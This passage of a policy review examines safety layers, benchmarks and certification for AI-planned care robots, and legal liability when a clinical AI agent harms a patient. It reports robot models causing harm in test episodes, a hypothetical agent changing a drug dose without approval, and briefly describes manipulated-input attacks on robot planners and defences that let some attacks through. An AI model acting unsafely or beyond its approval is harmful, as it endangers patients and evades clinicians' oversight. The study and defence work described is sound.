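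Making the stop mechanism independent of the planner also keeps one fault from disabling both. If the planner fails to detect a resident in dark clothes, a stop mechanism that relies on it will also fail. A planner that runs in a data centre can also lose its connection while the robot is moving.

Models also change much faster than robots. The previous planner, ER 1.6, came out in April 2026 and Google shut it down on 31 August, whereas a care home may keep a robot for ten years. With an independent stop, the manufacturer has to test each new planner but does not have to prove again that the robot can brake.

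Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The page says the models stop work when a person comes near, but adds that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when somebody was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. Pausing like this is a useful extra layer because a robot that pauses early seldom needs an emergency stop.

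Cutting the power to a wheeled robot leaves it standing, but a humanoid may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. A humanoid's safe state might instead be a controlled crouch, which takes time and needs working motors and balance software. This makes the last safety layer more complicated, and its reliability is harder to prove.

### Machinery law and robot standards

The main European law for these robots is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies to robots that reach the market from 20 January 2027. Robots that reach it up to 19 January must meet the directive. TÜV NORD, a German testing company, stresses that there is no transition period in which a manufacturer can choose between the two. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same dates.

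Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessment. Most are familiar hazards, such as vehicle lifts. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and a related one covers machines with such systems built in.

It is unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if its developer trained it by machine learning but fixed its weights before sale. Nemko, a certification company, writes that a machine needs outside assessment if an AI system performs a safety function. Conformance, a compliance consultancy, writes that the requirement depends on self-evolving behaviour. Which reading is correct could determine whether a manufacturer may certify a robot with a fixed AI person-detector without outside assessment. The law firm Baker McKenzie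 (2025) expected official guidance in 2026, which a manufacturer should check before relying on either reading.

On both readings, a safety function triggers outside assessment. A robot with a conventional stop and a language-model planner may therefore need no outside assessment of the planner under this law, although the EU's AI Act or medical-device law may still apply. The rule encourages good engineering by giving manufacturers a reason to keep AI out of the stop. It also means that a robot may enter a care home without an independent check of the planner that decides what it does.

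Two of the regulation's requirements help with planners. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Connected machines need protection against accidental or malicious corruption and, according to Conformance, must record changes to their software.

Standards supply the technical detail. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) review the main standards for robots, and the table draws on their review and on the law.

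| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | Does it address open-ended instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted, applies from 20 January 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU, including AI that performs safety functions | Only indirectly, through limits on task and space |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Published in 2025 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | No |
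| ISO 13482 | The 2014 edition, as Eide and Holt listed it in September | Personal care robots, such as ones that fetch objects or support a person who is walking | No |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Committee draft in September, so not yet a standard | Robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, including many humanoids | No |

Eide and Holt explain that the ISO texts cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops. None includes a test of whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise that it should decline one. Eide and Holt have a reason to emphasise this gap, because they work for a start-up that is proposing its own certification scheme. The gap is real, though, since a robot could meet every limit on speed and force while handing a resident somebody else's tablets.

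The engineering institute IEEE has projects on evaluating AI agents and robots with some general intelligence, but Eide and Holt say none yet leads to a certificate for a robot in use. 1X Technologies is shipping a two-legged robot for private homes, and Agility Robotics reports commercial use of its Digit robot in warehouses. The standard for balancing robots does not exist yet, so customers have to judge these machines without it.

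### Whether an instruction is safe

A scanner can detect a child in a robot's path, but it cannot determine that the robot should not hand the child hot coffee. Google DeepMind built its ASIMOV benchmarks to test this kind of judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which used generative models to turn real accounts of injuries and the operating limits of robots into realistic images and videos of safe situations becoming dangerous.

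The benchmark has three parts. In the first, the model estimates how likely and how serious an injury would be. The second tests whether the model stays within a particular robot's given limits, such as the force it may use. The third uses video to test whether the model detects danger as it develops. A demonstration on Google DeepMind's safety page shows the sort of answer the developers want. A model watching a child near an electrical outlet identifies the risk as electric shock and estimates the last moment when somebody could intervene.

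Eide and Holt report that every major model in the first tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine a robot's limits with physics and images. Models understood danger better in text than in pictures. Smaller, faster models usually did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots because they need answers quickly.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Utomo lists these results from Google DeepMind's July 2026 release, on two related tests:

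| Model | Follows safety instructions | Recognises a person within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The bottom row is the most useful to a buyer because it shows that a label such as "robotics model" is no evidence of safety. ER 1.6 was the company's latest robotics planner until July, yet it did far worse on both tests than general-purpose models. ER 2 scored much better, but it still got about one safety instruction in 48 wrong. A robot that faced 100 decisions like those in the test each day would make about two mistakes.

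Google DeepMind released a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the July models. It tests a planner that is in charge of a robot, and Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities. In a care home, they might look like this:

- The planner refuses a task that breaks an operating limit, such as lifting a resident who is too heavy for the robot.
- It triggers a protective stop when a motor fails or somebody comes too close.
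- It does not ask the action model to do something unfamiliar, such as folding a wheelchair it has never handled.
- It asks for help when an instruction is unclear, for example when two residents are called Maria.

These are more relevant to a care home than a score for judging pictures. Utomo points out that the launch post gives no figures for them and refers readers to a separate technical report. A hospital should ask its supplier for the figures on the exact version it plans to use.

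Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example. Even a perfect score would not lift this restriction. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the developers' guide, makes the user responsible for keeping the environment around the robot safe. A company building a care robot on this planner would have to resolve the restriction on healthcare use with Google before testing anything.

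### What robots do when they act

A model can recognise danger in a picture and still cause harm when it controls a robot arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, describes SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark that checks the whole movement as well as the final result. Action models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In a set of simulated household tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. For example, a robot might put a coffee pot on the burner as asked but hit something else on the way.

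A developer who reports only the success rate would count that run as perfect. The survey also mentions an evaluation in which researchers let a leading general model control a real robot's gripper directly. They stopped the tests after the model's actions damaged the hardware.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026), an evaluation from outside Google DeepMind, tested 12 language-model agents and five action models on simulated household hazards. The agents saw camera images and could pick up, place, move or refuse. Their instructions described the robot and told them to leave unrelated objects alone, but did not mention safety, so the test measured whether a model notices a hazard without a warning. The researchers set the models' reasoning to low. A developer who allowed more reasoning and gave explicit safety rules might get better results, but the models would answer more slowly.

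One of the action models had received special safety training. It caused harm in 10.3% to 37.9% of episodes, depending on the group, and it never avoided harm by staying still. In one group, 20.9% of episodes ended in harm and the other 79.1% were failures. Those failures do little to show that the model is safe, because a robot that avoids a hazard only because it misses its grip may become more dangerous when its grip improves.

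The test also illustrates why the layers depend on each other. An action model outputs arm commands at every step and cannot produce text to refuse a request, so someone has to build refusal into the planner or into a check between the planner and the action model.

### Checks between the planner and the arm

Manipulated inputs can make such robots act unsafely. Most defences put a separate program between the planner and the arm to check actions, like the checks on drug orders described earlier. The program might enforce rules about what must never happen or what must happen first, such as "do not release a cup unless there is a surface under it". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind is also developing automated attacks on its own models to find their weaknesses before others do.

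*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) compares several of these defences on 70 test cases. Its own rule-based planner, RuleGraph, let no attacks through and completed all the legitimate tasks, while an earlier defence, RoboGuard, let 10.0% of attacks through and completed 72.9% of the tasks. RuleGraph also carried out all 40 entirely safe instructions it was given in a separate test, so it did not get its safety score by refusing everything. This is a strong result, but the test was small. By the approximation used earlier, no successful attacks in 70 cases is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

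Blocking a bad instruction is easier than handling a hazard that develops during a harmless task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that defences which only abort the task handle such hazards badly. Suppose a resident asks for warm soup and a tea towel slides towards the burner while the robot is stirring. If the robot just stops, the burner stays on. It should turn off the heat, move the towel and then finish the soup. The paper's method gives the agent stored skills for such situations, but each skill is another action that somebody has to test.

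### Governance in the care-robot review

The November 2026 review by Ragusa and colleagues is the best overview of how care systems describe their own safeguards. It grades systems on the autonomy scale from A0 to A3 and on maturity, from M0 (a design on paper) through M1 (a prototype) and M2 (a pilot with real users) to M3 (sustained use).

The reviewers checked whether each of the 93 systems had a way to govern its decisions or actions, such as human approval, an override or an audit record. Privacy protection alone did not count. For 24 systems, they found either no such mechanism or too little information to tell.

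| Autonomy level | Systems | No governance identified, or too little described |
|---|---|---|
| A0: senses or passes on data | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| A1: analyses, alerts or recommends | 67 | 20 (30%) |
| A2: acts with a person's authorisation or supervision | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| A3: acts within set rules without immediate confirmation | 8 | 2 (25%) |

Only six of the 67 systems at A1, the second-lowest level, were robots, so the figure of 20 in 67 mainly describes monitoring software. The result still matters for care, because a system that sends nurses a false alarm every night changes how they work even though it never physically moves anything.

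The figure for A2 may be low because a developer whose system waits for a person's approval has to describe that approval to explain how the system works. However, the groups are small. If the 21 poorly described systems had been spread at random over A1 and A2, there would be about a 7% chance that one or none fell in A2.

Ragusa and colleagues caution that poor documentation does not prove that a system lacked safeguards. An engineering paper may omit the stop button because every reader would expect one. But a care home has to choose a system based on what the developer has written down, and it cannot assess an undocumented override.

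All seven A2 or A3 systems that had reached a pilot had at least one documented mechanism, and three of the seven were robots. One of these was a remote-controlled robot for home visits. Its operator chose the destination and could take back control while the robot steered itself there within limits. The pilots may have led to better safeguards, or the ethics committees that approve pilots may only have required better documentation.

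The review also covers only papers in English from 2018 to 2026, leaves out surgical robots, and includes a robot only if it belonged to a larger system for monitoring or care. It did not assess whether patients did better. Some robots are sold outside the kinds of system it covers, such as ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that starts conversations and gives reminders. ElliQ's makers sell it as a consumer device and leave clinical decisions to others, which probably made it much easier to bring to market.

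### Certifying a task or a robot

A certifier could approve a robot for a bounded task, such as carrying meal trays in one care home, or as a general-purpose machine that may attempt whatever people ask.

Eide and Holt argue for the bounded kind. In their proposal, each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. A robot approved to work unattended in a warehouse must qualify again in a care home, and experience in a care home does not count towards work in private houses. Physical assistance always needs live supervision. Whenever an exception occurs, the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces the problem, withdraws, notifies the responsible person and waits, in that order.

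Performance figures support narrow certificates. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics 2, with the same robot and hand, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to install one. A single certificate for "handling light bulbs" would hide this difference, and one for general household work would hide far more. Robots limited to bounded tasks are also in use at scale. Eide and Holt cite Diligent Robotics, which reports that its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million autonomous deliveries in hospitals.

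The proposal's thresholds need work. Before a robot can operate around residents with only conditional supervision, it must complete 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in total. But one intervention in 400 hours is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit. Eide and Holt describe the figures as unvalidated proposals.

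The main argument for general certification is that separate permissions for each task at each site would cost too much. A company that wanted its robot to do 30 tasks at each of 20 care homes would need 600 permissions. At 400 supervised hours each, that is 240,000 hours, or 27 years of continuous work by one robot. No company would pay for this, and residents would lose a machine valued mainly for helping with whatever they need. Safety could also suffer, because staff who cannot get a robot to do a simple extra job may lift a heavy resident themselves.

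A bounded certificate also does not stop people from asking a robot for other things. Eide and Holt give the example of a resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should decline kindly, call a nurse and record the request. Even a robot certified only for meal trays will eventually get such a request, so its certifier has to test how it handles tasks outside its permission. Those tests are much the same whatever task the robot is certified for, which is the best argument for doing some of the certification once rather than separately for each task.

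The two approaches can be combined by treating each layer of the robot separately. A certifier could assess the body, brakes and force limits once for each model of robot, because a collision does the same harm whatever the instruction was. It could test refusal, stopping and requests for help once for each version of the planner. The care home would then authorise individual tasks, grouping related ones, and enforce the list in software outside the planner. The 600 permissions would shrink to a few dozen, and each would need far fewer hours.

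It is premature to certify robots for general use without such a list while success rates for household tasks range from 32% to 92%. A care home that starts now might let a robot carry trays and fetch dropped objects, moving no faster than its stopping distance allows. If a resident asks for help standing up, the robot should call a caregiver and keep its arms still.

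## Who answers when an agent causes harm

If a doctor follows a static model's bad advice and harms a patient, the patient usually makes a claim against the doctor first. But an agent can change treatment without any doctor deciding to, so the patient may first have to work out which of several organisations made the mistake.

Suppose the heart-failure agent doubles a patient's spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg a day without a clinician's approval. Three weeks later she is in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm because her potassium is far too high. The agent had relied on a six-month-old normal potassium result. The foundation model did not account for the date, and the developer had not programmed the harness to reject old results. The hospital had ended prior review of the agent's orders a month earlier. The order carried the name of a cardiologist who never saw it.

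### The legal theories

To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Medical malpractice is negligence by a professional, so a court would compare the cardiologist's conduct with that of a reasonably competent cardiologist, usually with the help of expert witnesses.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that under American state law, the claimant generally has to prove that the product was badly made, badly designed or had inadequate warnings, and that this defect caused the injury.

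Causation can defeat either kind of claim even when the error is obvious, because some patients develop high potassium on the correct dose. Suppose that 2% of similar patients would do so within a month on 25 mg, and 5% on 50 mg. A simple estimate of the chance that the higher dose caused this patient's injury is

(5 − 2) / 5 = 60%

American civil courts generally ask whether the error more likely than not caused the harm, so she could win. If the risk on 50 mg were only 3%, the chance that the error caused the harm would be 33%, and she could lose even though the agent had clearly made a mistake.

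Under the law of principals and agents, one person answers for another who acts on their behalf. For example, a hospital pays for a nurse's careless dosing error even if it trained and supervised the nurse well. A legal agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for somebody else, owes them duties, and can be sued. An AI agent is software that cannot agree to anything and has no money to pay damages, so the law treats it as a tool or a product rather than a legal agent.

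A patient harmed by a clinical agent is worse off than if a nurse had made the same mistake. She has to prove that somebody built, chose or supervised the software carelessly, or that it was defective, instead of proving that one employee was careless. Legislators could close this gap by making hospitals liable for clinical agents as they are for employees, without giving the software legal status.

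### What each party had to do

The table sets out the main claims in simplified form. The details vary between countries and American states.

| Party | Duty | What the patient must prove | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model company | Supply a component that is not defective, and warn of known faults | The model was defective and made the agent unsafe | Model version, earlier fault reports, reruns of the stored case |
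| Agent developer | Design, test and describe the product so that it is reasonably safe | A safer design, such as a date check, would have prevented the injury | Design and test files, and the exact text the model received |
| Hospital | Take reasonable care in choosing, configuring and monitoring the agent | A careful hospital would have kept prior review or acted on warnings | The decision to end review, and monitoring alerts |
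| Supervising cardiologist | Give competent care in the role she accepted | A competent cardiologist in that role would have stopped the change | Her supervision agreement, workload and record of what she opened |
| Insurer | Pay the claims its policy covers | Usually, that an insured party is liable and the policy covers unattended actions | The policy, its exclusions and the date of the claim |

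The log of the agent's actions would help separate the first two claims. If the harness removed the date before calling the model, only the developer is at fault. If the model received the date and failed to use it, the patient could also blame the model company. The company would still have a good defence, because every foundation model sometimes fails to use a date it was given, and the developer could have caught the error with a line of ordinary code.

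Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that little case law covers how to divide liability for AI tools, and that the number of parties makes causation harder to establish. Each defendant in this case can truthfully point to something another did wrong.

### If the agent had only advised

If the agent had proposed the increase and the cardiologist had approved it, she would probably be the main defendant. Current American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI (AJMC, 2026). *AI in Health Care*, a review by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that clinicians who "rubber stamp" an AI assessment without independent judgement risk a negligence claim.

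A developer would have a better defence if a doctor made the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The same clause should protect a developer much less if its agent sends orders unattended, since no doctor makes a final decision.

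Rejecting an agent's advice carries a legal risk too. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A cardiologist who overrides a sound recommendation therefore needs to record, at the time, what information she had that the agent lacked.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

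In the EU, the patient's best claim may soon be against the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, even when a hospital uses it through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

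A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release, and a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would not help here, because a developer can easily test for out-of-date results.

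The rules on updates matter most for agents. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The European Union has removed this defence for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, if the manufacturer controls the updates. Control includes consenting to another company's updates. A developer that lets its supplier change the foundation model at will has probably consented, so it would be liable for an update that made the agent overlook dates. The model company could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proved that the developer's design or instructions caused the defect.

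A substantial modification legally makes an agent a new product, so an agent released in November 2026 could come under the new rules when its developer replaces the model. A hospital that substantially modifies an agent without the developer's consent, perhaps by removing its dose limits, takes on a manufacturer's liability for the result. A hospital that builds an agent for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

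The directive makes a case easier to prove in several steps:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the dose change and her potassium results.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. It can require an explanation that a layperson can follow.
3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product malfunctioned obviously or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, including a rule that requires logging.
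4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works. Courts have not yet decided what "likely" means, so it is unclear whether the fourth step would help a patient whose estimated chance of causation is 33%.

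If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards. No contract between them can reduce what they owe her. The directive covers injury, recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault easier to prove, for example when a patient claims that a hospital supervised an agent carelessly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari says the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act is a weak substitute for liability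 rules, because it sets safety duties and penalties but does not give injured patients damages. Some centre-right members also see gaps in the law, including Axel Voss, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### American cases and proposals

American courts have not settled who is liable for harm when an agent changes a patient's treatment. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that most of the lawsuits over health-related AI that it reviewed were at an early stage, and none had produced a finding on the merits. Many courts have held that software is not a product, which would rule out a product liability claim.

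The most useful ruling so far, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot. A mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with AI characters. In 2025 a federal district court allowed product liability claims about the chatbot's design, such as its alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed those based on what the chatbot said. It also let claims proceed against Google as a component maker, because the chatbot allegedly ran on Google's language model. ArentFox Schiff notes that Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026.

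The distinction between design and speech would help the spironolactone patient. Sending an order to a pharmacy is an action, so a court that followed *Garcia* could treat the missing date check as a design defect. If the agent had only told her to take 50 mg, the developer could argue that she was suing over speech.

Two newer suits will test claims about medical advice from a chatbot. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT-4o diagnosed a nervous-system disorder and dismissed warning signs before a clot in his lungs nearly killed him. *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* concerns a student who died after ChatGPT gave him information about drug interactions and doses. The plaintiffs in both cases accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. These are allegations about a consumer chatbot, but a ruling on unlicensed practice could matter a great deal to developers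 of clinical agents.

No federal statute divides responsibility for clinical AI. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes a March 2026 discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Deployers who substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it could count as developers. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each would be liable for the full loss. The draft is particularly relevant to university hospitals that adapt their own agents, because they could count as developers.

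### Doctronic's policy and Utah's terms

Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI system (Medical Economics, 2026). The company says this holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026). But insurance only provides money. It does not determine which standard a court applies or make the software a defendant, so a patient would still have to establish that the company or a clinician was liable. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, suggests that the coverage may influence how courts assign responsibility and advises clinicians to check their own exposure.

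The insurance policy's limits matter more for an agent than for a doctor, because one fault can injure many patients. American doctors often carry insurance that pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If an agent with the same cover injured 30 patients by misreading one rule, the policy would pay an average of at most $100,000 per patient, however serious the injuries. A regulator should set the annual limit according to the number of patients an agent treats.

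Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require the company to carry insurance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its activities, and the company must cover any claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from Doctronic's work. The waiver for the clinician named on a renewal covers only licensing penalties, so it would not stop a malpractice suit.

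JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor" and says that state law allows them to include restitution to users. Doctronic's agreement has no restitution clause, and it exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The company must log every decision and make the log available for review, but the agreement does not give patients a right to see it, so an injured patient may have to sue to find out whether she has a case. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned the state in May that failing to preserve decision logs badly weakens disciplinary review.

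### Should the named clinician answer?

There are good reasons to hold the supervising cardiologist responsible. She is easy to identify, carries insurance, and could lose her licence. Senior doctors already answer for how they supervise trainees. A doctor who expects to answer for an agent's orders also has a reason to read them. A lawyer interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive points out that physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards when they use agents.

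The argument fails if she cannot actually supervise, for example because the hospital gives her half an hour to check 100 dose increases. Holding her liable for an error she had no time to look for would not have prevented it, and it would give the hospital and the developer less reason to fix the problem.

The American Medical Association has taken two positions on this question that seem to conflict. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Nolan in January that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". In November the association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The positions are compatible only if physicians are responsible solely for decisions they actually made.

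A supervisor should answer for the checks she agreed to make and had the time, information and authority to carry out. She may also be at fault for accepting a role she knew to be impossible. The hospital should answer for the rest of the supervision, because it decided how many patients she would oversee.

### Responsibility and control

The association's broader principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The association assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause can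 make a hospital or doctor pay for losses that the vendor caused.

The principle gives a sensible answer in the spironolactone case. The developer and the hospital should both pay, because the developer could have added a date check and the hospital could have kept prior review. The cardiologist could have done very little to prevent the harm.

Hospitals reply that they cannot control what vendors hide, and that developers and vendors should monitor AI systems because many are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* summit that health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Flaws are harder to identify in an agent that keeps changing than in a static model, because staff can learn a static model's blind spots over time,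 but a changing agent may develop new ones.

The vendor should bear the loss if it knew something the hospital did not, for example if it had seen a dozen earlier cases of the agent using old results and told nobody. But the hospital still chose the product, set its permissions and stopped reviewing the agent's actions before they took effect. It could also have spent an afternoon testing the agent with an old potassium result. A large hospital can refuse to buy an agent if the vendor will not disclose faults and changes, although a rural clinic may not have the bargaining power to do so.

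Control should therefore include control of information. The European rule that presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence already works this way. The patient should not have to wait while the companies argue about their shares of the damages, and letting her recover the full amount from any liable party avoids that delay, but a hospital may then have to pay a bankrupt developer's share. Compulsory insurance for AI companies, which the American Medical Association also wants, would reduce that risk.

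### A burned technician and a fallen resident

In a laboratory, the scientist or safety officer who approved the agent's operating limits has the cardiologist's role. Suppose an agent adds a catalyst too fast, and the hot mixture burns a technician and ruins the reactor. In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay the technician without proof of fault and bar most negligence claims against the employer. The technician might still sue the agent's developer or the reactor's maker. Comparing the sensor readings with the approved limits would show whether the agent broke a limit or the limit was wrong. The EU directive would cover the burns but not the reactor, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

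In a care home, the caregiver who starts a robotic lift is in that position, as is the manager who authorised the robot for the task. If a resident falls while the caregiver is looking away, the manufacturer cannot simply blame the caregiver, because under the directive the foreseeable use of machinery includes lapses in concentration. The maker of the robot's planner may have a better defence if, like Google DeepMind, it told customers not to use the model for safety-critical work in healthcare. A robot manufacturer that ignored this warning would find it hard to pass the cost on to the planner's maker.

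### Reporting the harm and telling the patient

If the agent is a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer must normally report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. These rules do not cover agents that are not medical devices. For work accidents, such as the technician's burns, federal rules require employers to report a death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours.

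Utah's agreement with Doctronic fills part of the gap. The company must report any complaint and any known adverse outcome of a renewal, but the agreement sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. After the pilot ends, the company has 30 days to list all harm, complaints and legal action. Like the FDA's rules, these duties depend on somebody connecting the injury with the agent.

Patients can help make that connection if they know that an agent acted. Before Doctronic's agent handles a renewal, it must tell the patient that it is AI, who runs it, how the company will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. ArentFox Schiff recommends that healthcare providers also explain the AI's limitations and state that it is not a licensed clinician. One notice at the start may not be enough, since the plaintiff in *Winters* alleges that the chatbot's safety warnings faded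 over months of use.

A patient also cannot learn from a notice at enrolment which later decisions the agent made. After an injury, the hospital should tell her that the agent changed the dose, what information it used, and which companies supplied the agent. In the EU, the three-year period for bringing a product claim starts only when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she has only a prescription with the cardiologist's name on it, she may spend that time pursuing the wrong person.
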